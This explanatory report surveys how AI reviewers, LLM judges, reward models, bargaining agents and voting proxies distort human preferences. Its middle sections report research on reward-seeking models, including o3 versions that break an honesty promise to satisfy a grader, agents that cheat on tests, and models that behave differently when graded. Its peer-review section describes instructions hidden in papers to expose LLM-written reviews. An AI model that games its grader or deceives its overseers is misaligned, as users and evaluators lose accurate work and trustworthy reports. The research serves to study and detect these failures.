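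Area chairs who use AI add another source of error, and its direction is unclear. For the same reviewer scores, the odds of acceptance were about 24% higher when the meta-review was AI-assisted. The chairs were evidently not just copying a model's verdict, though. When Sharma and colleagues gave GPT-4o the reviews of 230 papers and let it decide alone, it accepted 19%, while the chairs had accepted 47%.

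### Conference rules in 2026

Most large computer science conferences either ban reviewers from using LLMs or allow limited help, according to Kim, Deng and colleagues. ICML 2026 had a policy of each kind and assigned each reviewer to one after asking authors and reviewers which they preferred. Even the permissive policy barred reviewers from asking an LLM to assess a paper's quality, list its strengths and weaknesses or suggest questions for the authors. Under both policies, reviewers had to read the paper and take responsibility for everything in their reviews. Area chairs received no specific guidance, and 75 of the 160 who answered a survey had used an LLM.

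To enforce the ban, ICML hid instructions in the papers to make an LLM include two unusual phrases in its review. The check caught 398 reviewers who had also submitted papers, and the conference rejected 497 of their submissions. The check flagged only about 1.5% of the reviews written under the ban. In the anonymous survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using an LLM, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy admitted a prohibited use. Some blamed their workload, and others hadn't known what was allowed.

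ICLR 2026 focused on the finished review. *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows* reports that the conference could reject a reviewer's own papers if their review contained false claims, invented references or signs of careless LLM use. This rule is easier to enforce because anyone can check a reference. It does little about an accurate review that applies the wrong priorities, or about three accurate reviews that all overlook the same problem.

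Several respondents to the ICML survey wanted conferences to supply an approved LLM and log its use. An area chair could also use the log to see how many of a paper's reviews had relied on the same model.

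## AI judges that stand in for human raters in training and testing

Training and testing a language model takes far more judgments of its answers than people could supply, so AI developers leave most of this work to other models. A faulty AI judge used in training can affect everything the trained model later writes, including consultation summaries and paper reviews, whereas a single faulty AI review affects only one paper.

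### From one rater's choice to a tested model

Suppose a company wants a model that summarises consultation responses well. The company shows a rater two summaries of the shopkeeper's comment about the bus lane. Summary A is short and smooth but mentions only deliveries. The rater prefers Summary B, which is longer and clumsier but includes her condition about the school crossing.

A reward model then learns from thousands of such choices. It scores each answer, and training adjusts the scores to fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. The record contains both summaries and the winner, but not the rater's reason. From this example alone, the reward model could learn that people want summaries to keep conditions, or just that they like longer summaries.

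Next, the company trains the new model by reinforcement learning (RL). The model writes many summaries, the reward model scores them, and training makes the model more likely to write the kinds that score highly. Developers call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Finally, an LLM judge tests the new model, often by comparing its answers with the previous version's.

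| Step | What it works from | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Rater | Both summaries in full | – |
| Reward model | The two summaries and which one won | The rater's reason and strength of preference |
| New model | A score for each summary it writes | The choices behind the score |
| Test judge | The new summaries and a prompt | Any rater's opinion of these summaries |

Developers can also skip the raters and give an LLM judge written criteria, such as "prefer complete and accurate summaries". The judge then relies on a developer's description of a good choice instead of learning from choices people made. In coding, the grader is often a program that runs tests on the answer, so people's preferences affect the grade only through what the test writers chose to check.

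### Order, length and a model's own style

*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) cites earlier studies in which LLM judges favoured answers because of their position, length or resemblance to the judge's own writing. Some of these biases do more harm than others.

Position bias is the easiest to deal with. Suppose a judge picks the first of two equally good answers 60% of the time. If it compares every pair in both orders, each model wins (60 + 40) ÷ 2 = 50% of the time. The bias still adds noise, but it causes systematic drift only if a developer always puts the same model first.

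Reversing the order doesn't correct a bias toward length, because the longer answer stays longer in either position. Training can amplify this bias, since a model rewarded slightly more for longer answers will learn to write them. But the longer answer is sometimes better, as with Summary B. To tell whether a judge is rewarding length itself, a developer could pad an answer with words that add nothing and check whether its score rises.

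A judge's bias toward its own style would matter most when a company uses one of its models to grade another. Wataoka and colleagues proposed in 2024 that the bias may arise because judges favour text that is predictable to them, which includes their own. Recent measurements are mixed. In peer review, a simulation found a strong preference for AI-written papers, but there was no clear sign of one in real submissions.

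Li looked for the same bias in 1,106 attempts at web tasks by four AI agents, which experts had labelled as successes or failures. A judge built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet accepted Claude's failures 5.7 percentage points more often than other agents' failures on the same tasks. But all 15 automatic evaluators in the study were more lenient towards Claude's failures, by an average of 5.0 points, so the gap apparently arose because those failures were more convincing rather than because of favouritism.

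Other results were mixed. A Qwen judge accepted Qwen's successes 10.8 points more often than other agents' successes, while a Llama judge accepted Llama's failures 7.9 points less often than other agents' failures. Eleven of the 14 same-family comparisons showed no clear effect. Developers should therefore test each judge for self-preference rather than assume that it exists or that using a rival company's model would remove it.

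Researchers can bring an AI judge's judgments closer to people's by training it on human ratings, which is how DeliberationJudge was trained to assess opinion summaries. This helps with the judge's own habits, but not when the raters disagree with one another.

### What one score does to mixed preferences

A reward model usually gives each answer a single score, as if all the choices came from one person. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, asked how much this can cost a population whose members want different things. They use "distortion" in a narrower sense than the rest of this subject does, as a ratio:

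distortion = best achievable average utility / average utility the method delivers

Utility is the benefit a person gets from an answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. Distortion is the ratio of the utility a population could have had to the utility it gets, in the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 1 would be perfect, and a distortion of 10 means that some population could get only a tenth of the benefit it might have had.

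The definition also needs an assumption about how people choose. Gölz and colleagues use the Bradley–Terry model, in which a person who gets utility *u*(A) from one answer and *u*(B) from another picks A with probability:

1 / (1 + e^(−β(*u*(A) − *u*(B))))

This is a logistic curve with steepness β. People choose almost at random when β is low and nearly always pick the answer they prefer when β is high, even if they prefer it only slightly.

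Suppose 60 people get a utility of 0.1 from answer A and nothing from answer B, while 40 people get 1.0 from B and nothing from A. A's average utility is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, and B's is 0.4 × 1.0 = 0.40. With a steepness of 20, each of the 60 picks A with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−2)), or 88.1%, and the other 40 almost never pick it. A therefore wins 0.6 × 88.1% = 52.8% of the pooled comparisons. The reward model scores A higher, the new model learns to give A, and people get less than a sixth of the benefit B would have given them.

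In this example, the 60 people with a slight preference and the 40 with a strong one each gave a single click, so the data didn't record how strongly they felt. Nobody misreported anything, and the reward model predicted the pooled choices correctly.

Less consistent raters would have produced a better result. With a steepness of 10, the 60 people would pick A only 73.1% of the time, A would win 43.9% of comparisons, and the model would learn to give B. People with weak preferences often pick the other answer, so their inconsistency carries information about how much they care. In this example, once the steepness passes about 16, that information is no longer enough for the model to learn to give B.

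Gölz and colleagues compare three training methods. The first is RLHF, described above. The second, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), trains the new model on the comparisons without building a separate reward model, and is equivalent to RLHF in their analysis. The third, Nash Learning from Human Feedback (NLHF), looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in head-to-head comparisons, without scoring answers individually.

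Developers usually also limit how far training can move a model from its original behaviour, which changes the results:

| Method | Distortion without that limit | Distortion with it |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF and DPO | At least about β, at most of the order of β² | Can grow exponentially with β, or have no upper bound |
| NLHF | About β/2 | About β/2 |
| Any method, with one comparison per person | At least about β/2 | At least about β/2 |

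Whether RLHF's distortion has an upper bound depends on how the developer picks the pairs of answers that people compare. Gölz and colleagues show that the distortion can grow exponentially with steepness when the two answers are drawn independently. If the choice of one answer depends on the other, the distortion can be arbitrarily large even at a fixed steepness.

The last row of the table matters most for fidelity. If each person supplies only one comparison, no training method can avoid some loss, because different populations can produce the same pattern of choices. This happens because the probability of choosing an answer follows an S-shaped curve, so a preference ten times as strong doesn't make a choice ten times as likely. If each person voted for an answer with a probability equal to its utility, counting votes would reveal the average utility.

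NLHF is the best of the three methods by this measure, but it would not have helped the 40 people who wanted B, because with only two answers available it also picks the one that wins most comparisons. At a steepness of 20, its theoretical worst case is about 10, so the example's ratio of 6.7 is within that limit. A developer could instead ask raters how strongly they prefer an answer, though people may use the scale differently.

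These results describe worst cases and don't measure how much utility any actual model has lost. They also depend on comparing one person's utility with another's. Someone who thinks the majority should decide would see nothing wrong with A. Still, the same problem affects public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare models' answers and a single Bradley–Terry model turns their votes into a ranking. A model that many people slightly prefer can rank above one that fewer people find much more useful.

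### Pushing too hard against a fixed judge

Even if everyone wants the same thing and the reward model is only slightly wrong, training can turn that small error into a large one because it selects for whatever scores highest.

In a made-up case, a model can lengthen its summaries by *x* hundred words. Added detail at first improves a summary and then makes it worse, so true quality is 4*x* − *x*². The judge assesses quality correctly but adds 2 points for every hundred words added.

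| Extra length (hundreds of words) | True quality | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 |

Up to 200 extra words, the score and the quality rise together, so a developer would have good reason to trust the judge. Beyond that, the score keeps rising while the summaries get worse, which researchers call over-optimisation. According to Li, Gao and colleagues showed in 2023 that optimising against a fixed reward model eventually lowered true quality while the model's score continued to rise.

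Stopping early helps, but the developer needs another measure of quality to know when to stop. Replacing the judge with people doesn't fully solve the problem either. Li cites a 2025 finding by Wen and colleagues that training on human feedback can make people more likely to accept the trained model's wrong answers.

### Models that learn what the grader rewards

A model can over-optimise without any notion of a judge. One that pads its summaries may have picked up the habit because it scored well. A model may also work out what the grader rewards and act on that, in which case researchers call it a reward-seeker.

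Developers find it hard to tell the two apart, or to tell a reward-seeker from a model that does what its users want, because all of them can behave identically as long as the grader rewards what users want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research, therefore created a conflict between what the grader rewards and what users want. They studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of one RL run, before any safety training.

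They used harmless choices of coding style, such as whether to build a list with a loop or with a more compact expression called a comprehension. The test had three steps:

1. An LLM wrote thousands of fictional documents, including memos, news articles and papers. In one collection, OpenAI's automatic grader favours comprehensions and users favour loops. In the other, the preferences are the opposite way round.
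2. The researchers trained one copy of the model on each collection. The documents described what the grader and the users preferred, but not how any AI model responded.
3. Both copies did the same coding tasks, and the researchers compared how often each used comprehensions.

After the first collection, the model should write more loops if it follows users and more comprehensions if it follows the grader. The researchers kept the preferences out of the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve them or recognise that it was being tested. They described two conflicting preferences because early trials with one had failed. A model that learned only that the grader liked comprehensions might infer that users liked them too, and write them to please the users.

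To validate the test, the researchers trained models to please one known party, and the test identified that party on short Python tasks. They then applied the test to o3, setting the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, invented EU laws about coding style.

On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions of o3 sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. The balance changed little in comparisons that left the grader out, such as users against leadership. If the only reason for the shift were that later models absorb documents better, these comparisons should have shifted too.

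Coding style is trivial, so Højmark and colleagues also tested a case where following the grader does harm. The model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest, and could complete a coding task only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| What the model had learned from the documents | Early version | Late version |
|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards finishing the task, leadership prefers honesty | 40% | 87% |
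| The grader rewards honesty, leadership prefers finishing the task | 24% | 9% |

The late version followed the grader in both conditions, breaking its promise when the grader rewarded that and mostly keeping it when the grader rewarded honesty, even though leadership wanted the opposite. It had broken the promise about as often before reading any documents, so the 87% doesn't mean that the documents made it dishonest. But documents about a grader that rewards honesty nearly stopped it from breaking the promise. The late model's honesty seems to have depended on what it had learned about the grader.

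The finding is limited to one RL run, mostly on coding tasks, and OpenAI's safety training might have changed the result. In some settings the models often failed to recall what the documents had taught them. The strength of the trend varied between sets of tasks. However, the models sometimes stated the motive openly. In a separate set of tests, two versions of o3 reasoned about a grader in 30–32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%, so some of those actions came without any stated reasoning about a grader.

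In a first attempt to repeat the result on another model, vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, applied the method to Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published versions from before and after RL with automatically checked answers. Its training differed from o3's, so both results can be right, but this kind of RL evidently does not always produce reward-seeking.

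To explain such differences, researchers need to measure what makes a trait spread during training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a mathematical framework for this called Trait Selection Decomposition. It quantifies the training pressures that make some of a model's traits more common during RL, and the team tested it on several RL pipelines.

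*Physics of RL* uses a toy model to argue that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, and some arithmetic shows why it might. Suppose training divides its steps equally between 100 kinds of task. A habit that earns reward in only one kind is reinforced in 1% of steps, while reward-seeking, or working out what the grader will reward, can be reinforced in all of them. With only ten kinds of task, the narrow habit would be reinforced in 10% of steps. In the toy model, reward-seeking still takes over when it is rarer at the start of training, if the variety of tasks increases enough. Each tenfold drop in its starting rate can be offset by multiplying the variety by roughly the same factor.

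If this holds for large models, it complicates the usual way developers fix a bad habit, which is to train on a wider range of tasks so that the habit no longer scores well. A reward-seeker that correctly works out what each new grader rewards would still score well.

The behaviour may not spread far beyond graded tasks. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment from August 2026 in which Qi and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find. The resulting model cheated freely on benchmark-style tasks. When requests had nothing to do with hacking or grading, such as help with a terrorist plot, it refused, as the ordinary version did. It stopped refusing only when the researchers told it that it would be graded and made a grader visible.

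That is fairly good news for someone who asks such a model to summarise comments, since an ordinary request doesn't look like a graded task. But it is a problem for testing, because a test often does look like one and may therefore measure behaviour that users rarely see instead of the behaviour they usually see.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models which often reason about the evaluation itself unexpectedly respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. The tests therefore overstated how often these models would misbehave, though for other models or behaviours the error could go the other way. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests were still somewhat useful for comparing models.

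The newest models cheat less on the available tests. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, the security startup Gray Swan found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated at a rate of 0.8% across 25 scenarios, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at a rate of 4.1%. Several other companies' models had rates above 10%. Even at 0.8%, an agent that works all day and meets 100 independent opportunities to cheat would have a 55% chance of taking at least one. These figures also count only cheating, and a model can follow its grader's preferences without breaking any rule.

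### When the judged model changes

When a company updates a model, it often keeps the same judge and compares the old and new scores. The comparison seems fair because the judge hasn't changed. Li tested whether the judge's errors also stay the same.

The main test used 35 publicly released coding agents and 250 real software problems. Three LLM judges, GPT-5 mini, GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash, read each problem and an agent's proposed fix, then decided whether the fix worked. Running the software's own tests showed whether the judges were right.

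For a typical agent, GPT-6 Sol accepted 40% of the fixes that failed, and the other two judges accepted about 66%. On the same problems, the judges were 21 to 26 percentage points more likely to accept a failed fix from an agent in the more capable half than one from the rest. Li found the same pattern in eight versions of a different family of coding agents.

The effect on a comparison is easy to calculate. Suppose the old and new versions each solve half of the problems, and the judge accepts 90% of working fixes from both. It accepts 40% of the old version's failures but 60% of the new version's, because they look more plausible:

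Old version: 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 40% = 65%

New version: 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 60% = 75%

The company sees a ten-point improvement that doesn't exist. If the judge's rates had stayed at 90% and 40%, a real ten-point improvement would have looked like five points, because the judged difference would be the real one multiplied by 0.9 − 0.4. Errors that stay the same make progress look smaller, but errors that vary with the model can show progress where there is none or hide a decline.

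In Li's 60 comparisons between successive versions, each by a single judge, the judges overrated the newer version by an average of 2.8 points. In eight comparisons, the judge reported a clear improvement that the software tests couldn't confirm. One update to a Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent lowered its real success rate by 0.4 points, which is indistinguishable from no change, but two judges scored the updated agent 8 and 9.6 points higher. No judge in this part of the study confidently rated a clearly worse version as better. In most of the eight comparisons, the newer version scored slightly higher on the tests, so the judges' mistake was mainly overconfidence.

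GPT-6 Sol made a more serious reversal when rating customer-service agents. The official score depends only on whether the customer's records end up correct. By that measure, Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded on 71.1% of retail tasks and GPT-4o on 62.0%, yet GPT-6 Sol rated GPT-4o 17.8 points higher than Claude. The agents' instructions also told them not to use a tool and write to the customer in the same turn. Claude broke this rule in every conversation, and GPT-4o broke it much less often. GPT-6 Sol mentioned the rule in about a third of the successful Claude conversations it rejected.

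GPT-6 Sol wasn't clearly wrong, because its prompt asked whether the agent had followed the policy. It applied a stricter standard than the official score, much as AI reviewers of scientific papers sometimes apply a standard that the field doesn't use. A company that cares about the rule might prefer its verdict, but one that cares only about the outcome would have chosen the worse agent by relying on it. A more accurate judge wouldn't have helped unless somebody had first decided which standard mattered.

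The cause of the leniency towards strong agents is still unknown. Li tested whether the agents' own reports were persuading the judges by randomly adding the agents' closing messages to what the judges saw, and found no increase in the number of failures they accepted. Some of the judges' apparent mistakes may instead be errors in the software tests. When another model checked a sample of failed fixes that most of the judges had accepted, it disputed the test result for 23% of them. But it disputed results no more often for strong agents than for weak ones, so faulty tests probably don't explain the leniency.

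A company can't find this problem by rechecking its judge on old answers, because the new errors occur on the new model's answers. Correcting the new model's score with the judge's error rates on the old model's answers usually made the score less accurate.

### What AI judges do well

Without an AI judge, often very little would be judged. In Li's study, three models produced more than 26,000 verdicts on software fixes within about three days. Li also prepared 489 fixes for two people to check independently, but none of those 978 human checks had been done when the paper appeared. Training needs a score for every attempt the new model makes, and it isn't practical for people to judge each one.

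AI judges are also reasonably consistent. When the three judges reassessed 100 fixes, they repeated 86 to 91% of their earlier verdicts. Two experts who labelled the same attempts at web tasks agreed on 89%. The figures measure different things, a judge's agreement with itself and agreement between two people, but they suggest that random error isn't the main objection to AI judges.

For broad comparisons, a judge's systematic errors may not matter much either. The three judges' rankings of all 35 coding agents correlated at 0.71 to 0.79 with the ranking from the software tests. A developer could reasonably use them to discard the weakest of 35 candidates. Choosing between two successive versions is much harder, because half the real differences in the study were under five points and the judges' errors were often about as large.

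Combining judges from different companies can help when their errors point in opposite directions. On the customer-service tasks, three of the four judges favoured Claude and one favoured GPT-4o. When Li counted a conversation as successful only if at least three judges accepted it, the error in the retail comparison was half a point, compared with nearly 27 points when GPT-6 Sol judged alone. On the coding tasks, where the judges erred in the same direction, a majority vote was no more accurate than the average judge.

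## AI agents that bargain and vote for a person

A personal agent conveys its user's preferences by acting on them, for example by agreeing a price or casting a vote, and the user may see only the result. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) lists products already on the market that dispute bills, cancel subscriptions and phone small businesses for prices on a user's behalf. A finished bargain contains no record of what the user would have agreed to in person, so it is harder to check for distortion than a summary, which can be compared with the original comment.

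### A market with no human sign-off

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market that the company ran for employees in its San Francisco office in December 2025. Each of the 69 volunteers got a $100 budget. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, their prices and their preferred bargaining style. Anthropic turned the answers into instructions for each person's agent. The agents then posted items, haggled and closed deals on Slack without consulting anyone.

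Four versions of the market ran in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then a leading model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker one. Only the deals from one all-Opus version were carried out. The agents in that version made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then met and handed over the goods, including a snowboard and a bag of 19 ping-pong balls.

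Each person's instructions stayed the same and the models were assigned at random, so differences in results can be attributed to the agents. The last column shows how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed.

| Measure | Opus compared with Haiku | Probability by luck |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | About 2 more | 0.1% |
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher | 3% |
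| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower | 1.5% |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.2 points higher | 38% |

These sums are substantial, since the median item sold for $12. In one case, the same seller's broken bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. The price estimates cover only completed deals, and Anthropic notes that they may be too high if Opus was also better at finding good opportunities.

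### Why satisfaction is a poor measure of fidelity

People represented by Haiku got worse deals but hardly seemed to notice. The average fairness rating was 4.05 for deals made by Opus and 4.06 for those made by Haiku, on a scale from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 their Haiku results.

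Anthropic showed these people the results of all four markets before asking for a ranking, an advantage that ordinary customers lack. Someone who uses an agent to sell a bicycle sees only one price. They may be pleased with $38 and have no way of knowing that another agent would have got $65.

Still, the ratings are weak evidence that people can't tell good agents from bad ones. At least 20 of the 28 people would have had to favour Opus for the result to be statistically significant. If 61% of all users really preferred their Opus results, the share Anthropic found, an experiment this size would detect that preference only about one time in six. The fairness scale may also hide a difference. If its two ends stood for the buyer and the seller, Haiku's bad purchases and bad sales would shift the average in opposite directions and cancel out.

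Users' satisfaction also depends on things other than how faithfully the agent represents them, such as the fun of the experiment and the free $100. One agent bought its user a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. The choice evidently matched his taste, but he probably wouldn't have bought a second one himself.

Price also doesn't fully measure how faithfully an agent represents a person. One participant asked his agent to be nice to his colleagues and not to haggle, so a lower price may have matched his wishes. A better test would compare each deal with what the person asked for in the interview, including sellers' minimum prices.

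In another negotiation experiment, *Choose Your Agent* (2026), participants did best overall when an AI negotiated for them, but they preferred an AI that only gave advice. Many of those who preferred the adviser thought it was more effective, and many mentioned trust and control. People who want control can reasonably give up some money for it, so their choice doesn't show which agent served them better.

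### Requests to bargain hard

Some volunteers in Project Deal wanted a friendly agent, while others told theirs to negotiate hard and open with a low offer. Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and identify the people who asked for aggressive bargaining. Those people sold items for about $6 more, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher. Once Anthropic adjusted for the higher asking prices, the difference shrank to about $1, which could be due to chance. Aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more than other buyers, which could also be due to chance.

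One explanation is that the agents didn't follow the instructions. Anthropic doubts this because an agent told to talk like an exasperated cowboy did so enthusiastically. But this example shows only that agents can follow instructions about tone. An agent can sound tough and still concede as quickly as a polite one, so telling it to be tough might change the wording of its offers but not the price.

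Hard bargaining may also not have helped in this market. A buyer who opens with a very low offer can lose the item to someone else, and the agents on both sides were versions of Claude, which may tend to settle near the middle.

The experiment may have been too small to detect an effect of the instructions. Anthropic's figures for buyers are compatible with aggressive instructions saving up to about $3.30 per item, which is more than the $2.45 buyers gained from having Opus, or costing up to about $4.50. The data therefore don't establish Anthropic's conclusion that the choice of model mattered much more than the instructions.

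Bargaining style did affect prices in other experiments. In *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?* (2025), simulated sellers assigned a competitive personality got an average price of 55.96, compared with 43.63 for altruistic ones, but these agents had no human user. Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) had people write instructions for agents that bargained for them. According to *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), the outcomes varied more than when people bargained with one another directly. This variation shows that instructions can matter, but not that agents convey preferences faithfully, since some people may just be better at writing instructions.

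Project Deal was also an easy test. The participants were colleagues who volunteered from the company that makes the agents, and nobody had much to gain by tricking another person's agent. Insurers and landlords have more reason to try. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) simulates such opponents, which use seven bargaining tactics. Each simulated user sets a minimum acceptable result in advance, and some forbid the agent to mention a sensitive fact. An evaluator can therefore check whether an agent keeps to what its user authorised when the other side pushes for more.

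### What written instructions leave out

People find their wishes hard to put into words, so those wishes can get lost before an agent starts to bargain. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) give the example of a traveller who asks for the cheapest flight and gets one with an extremely long layover. The agent followed the instruction, but the traveller had a limit on layover length that they hadn't stated.

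To measure this loss, the researchers asked 267 people in the United States to choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, such as a guaranteed sum and a chance of a larger one. The participants then wrote instructions for an agent that would make similar choices for them. They went on to make 13 new choices, and the researchers counted how many of these Claude Opus 4.5 predicted correctly.

| What the agent knew about the person | Choices predicted |
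|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from the person's 13 choices | 73% |
| The person's 13 choices | 74% |

Written instructions raised the agent's accuracy by only six percentage points over having no information about the person. Two past choices helped as much, provided they weren't from the easiest questions. A standard economic model given all 13 choices predicted 75% correctly, so much of the remaining error probably comes from people's inconsistency rather than from the agent.

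Participants also chose whether an agent given their instructions or one given their past choices should act for them. Excluding ties, 56% picked the more accurate agent, which is not clearly better than chance. People who can't tell which agent represents them better are unlikely to notice when an agent starts to represent them badly.

When Ellis and Huang gave the agent both the written instructions and the past choices, and the two implied different answers, Claude followed the instructions in 67% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 49%. Someone who switches from one company's agent to another's may therefore get different decisions without having changed their mind.

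### How a voting proxy is built

A voting proxy, or digital twin, predicts how a person would vote on questions they have not answered. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, a doctoral thesis, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) describes proxies built from an online experiment during Brazil's 2022 presidential election. The method has three steps:

1. Volunteers repeatedly choose between two policies, drawn from 67 in the programmes of the two main candidates. They also give details such as their age, education and political orientation.
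2. The researchers turn each choice into a short text that describes the person and the policy they picked, and train an LLM on these texts.
3. The model receives a description of another person and a pair of policies, and predicts which policy that person would choose.

The best of six models predicted 77% of individual choices correctly. The researchers also calculated each policy's win rate among all 267 volunteers, which is the number of times people chose it divided by the number of times it appeared in a pair. They tested how well a small sample could reproduce these win rates. A random 5% of the volunteers, about 13 people, accounted for roughly 30% of the variation in win rates between policies. Adding the model's predictions for some of the other volunteers raised this to about 75%. With a sample of 25%, the predictions added only 7 to 10 percentage points.

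The thesis reprints this experiment from a 2024 paper that used models of the GPT-3.5 generation, so current models might do better. But the measure is based on correlation, so it can make a proxy look more faithful than it is. Suppose three policies have true win rates of 30%, 50% and 70%, and the proxies estimate 40%, 50% and 60%. The correlation is perfect, even though the proxies have halved the gaps between the policies and made the public look less divided.

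All six models also predicted liberals' choices better than those of conservatives and centrists, and graduates' choices better than non-graduates', even when the researchers trained them on equal numbers from each group. Studies of American opinion show similar problems. Pew Research Center reports that AI estimates tend to stereotype groups, represent Republican views less well than Democratic ones and understate disagreement. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) found stereotyping and ideological bias in a set of 19 sub-studies.

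Proxies also do worse on unfamiliar questions. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns tested one for Verasight, a survey firm with a commercial interest in human respondents. The proxy came within 2.1 percentage points of a real poll on approval of President Trump, but was up to 12.8 points off on newer or less prominent questions. A proxy would be most useful for those questions, since polls already cover the others.

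*Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) recommends correcting AI predictions of people's views by surveying a random sample. Suppose proxies put support for a policy at 60% in the whole population. Among the people in a random survey, they predict 58% support, but only 50% say they support it. The proxies are eight points too high, so the corrected estimate is 60 − 8 = 52%. The correction can fix an estimate of what the population wants, but not a vote that a proxy has cast for one person. The paper also warns that good overall accuracy can hide weak predictions for a small group, and that the correction becomes unreliable when the survey includes only a few members of that group.

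### Proxies that take part without asking

*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI agents debate on behalf of their users. An agent interviews its user and keeps notes on their views. It can then join new debates by itself, write an opinion for the user and rank proposed group statements.

Opinions that agents wrote from their notes alone resembled one another more than those written after a new interview on the topic, with average similarity of 0.745 versus 0.649, where 1 means the same meaning. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same four words. Longer notes about the user didn't make the opinions more distinctive. Only 33 opinions came from interviews, and people willing to be interviewed may have more unusual views. But the results suggest that when an agent has no information about its user's view on a topic, it gives the model's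 usual view instead.

Users can correct any opinion, but only 8 of 91 have ever done so. A correction doesn't change what the agent has already contributed to similar debates. An agent that joins many debates therefore saves its user more time, but leaves them more to correct if it has misunderstood their views.

### Delegates and trustees

So far, a faithful agent has meant one that does what its user would do. Political theorists call such a representative a delegate. A trustee instead uses its own judgement about what is good for the people it represents. Edmund Burke told the voters of Bristol in 1774 that their member of parliament should act this way. An agent acting as the shopkeeper's delegate would vote against the bus lane, while one acting as her trustee might conclude that the lane would bring her more customers within ten years and vote for it.

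Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, compared the two roles using 100 fictional American voters. For the delegate, a model predicted each voter's choice from a biography. For the trustee, it estimated how much the voter would gain from a "yes" or a "no", on a scale from 0 to 100. One version combined the short-term and long-term gains as follows:

total = *α* × short-term gain + (1 − *α*) × long-term gain

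The trustee chose the vote with the higher total. Suppose the shopkeeper's scores for "yes" are 40 in the short term and 70 in the long term, and her scores for "no" are 60 and 50. If *α* is 0.8, "no" wins by 58 to 46. If *α* is 0.2, "yes" wins by 64 to 52. Her scores are the same in both cases, so the designer's choice of *α* decides her vote.

The researchers also asked each model for its own opinion of every policy. On contested policies, such as immigration and the minimum wage, trustees that emphasised the long term moved towards the model's opinion. With Claude Sonnet, the share of votes that agreed with it rose from 57% to 72%, and with GPT-4o from 63% to 83%. The change depended heavily on the voter's party:

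| Fictional voters | Delegate agrees with the model's opinion | Long-term trustee agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 19% | 62% |
| Independents | 78% | 81% |
| Democrats | 92% | 86% |

The gap between Republicans and Democrats shrank from 73 percentage points to 24, so the votes depended much less on whom the agent represented. Convergence can be appropriate, since people with different politics can share an interest in safe drinking water. On five policies with broad expert agreement, including vaccination and fluoridation, trustees mostly moved towards the experts. But the models already agreed with the experts on all five, so the smaller partisan gap and the move towards the experts could both come from a drift towards the model's own opinion.

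The evidence is weaker because the voters were fictional, so there were no real people's wishes for comparison, and the 19% for Republicans may itself reflect a stereotype. The models are also old. Even so, the experiment helps to show when a departure from someone's stated preference counts as distortion. If the shopkeeper has asked her agent to use its judgement, and it relies on facts she can check and goals she holds, a vote for the bus lane may be faithful to what she wants. The vote is a distortion if she asked for a delegate, or if the agent would have voted the same way for almost anyone. On contested questions, only her permission can justify using a trustee, because no expert answer could justify overriding her.

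A strict delegate isn't always faithful either, as in the example of the traveller with the long layover. An agent has to interpret what its user says, and a good interpretation draws on the user's other wishes rather than the model's opinions.

### Preferences that settle nothing

A person's stated preferences sometimes don't determine which option an agent should choose for them. Suppose someone ranks a bicycle first, a desk second, a lamp third and a chair fourth. The ranking doesn't show whether they would rather have the bicycle and the chair or the desk and the lamp, because that depends on how much they want each item. A faithful agent would say that the ranking doesn't settle the choice, or ask the person which pair they prefer.

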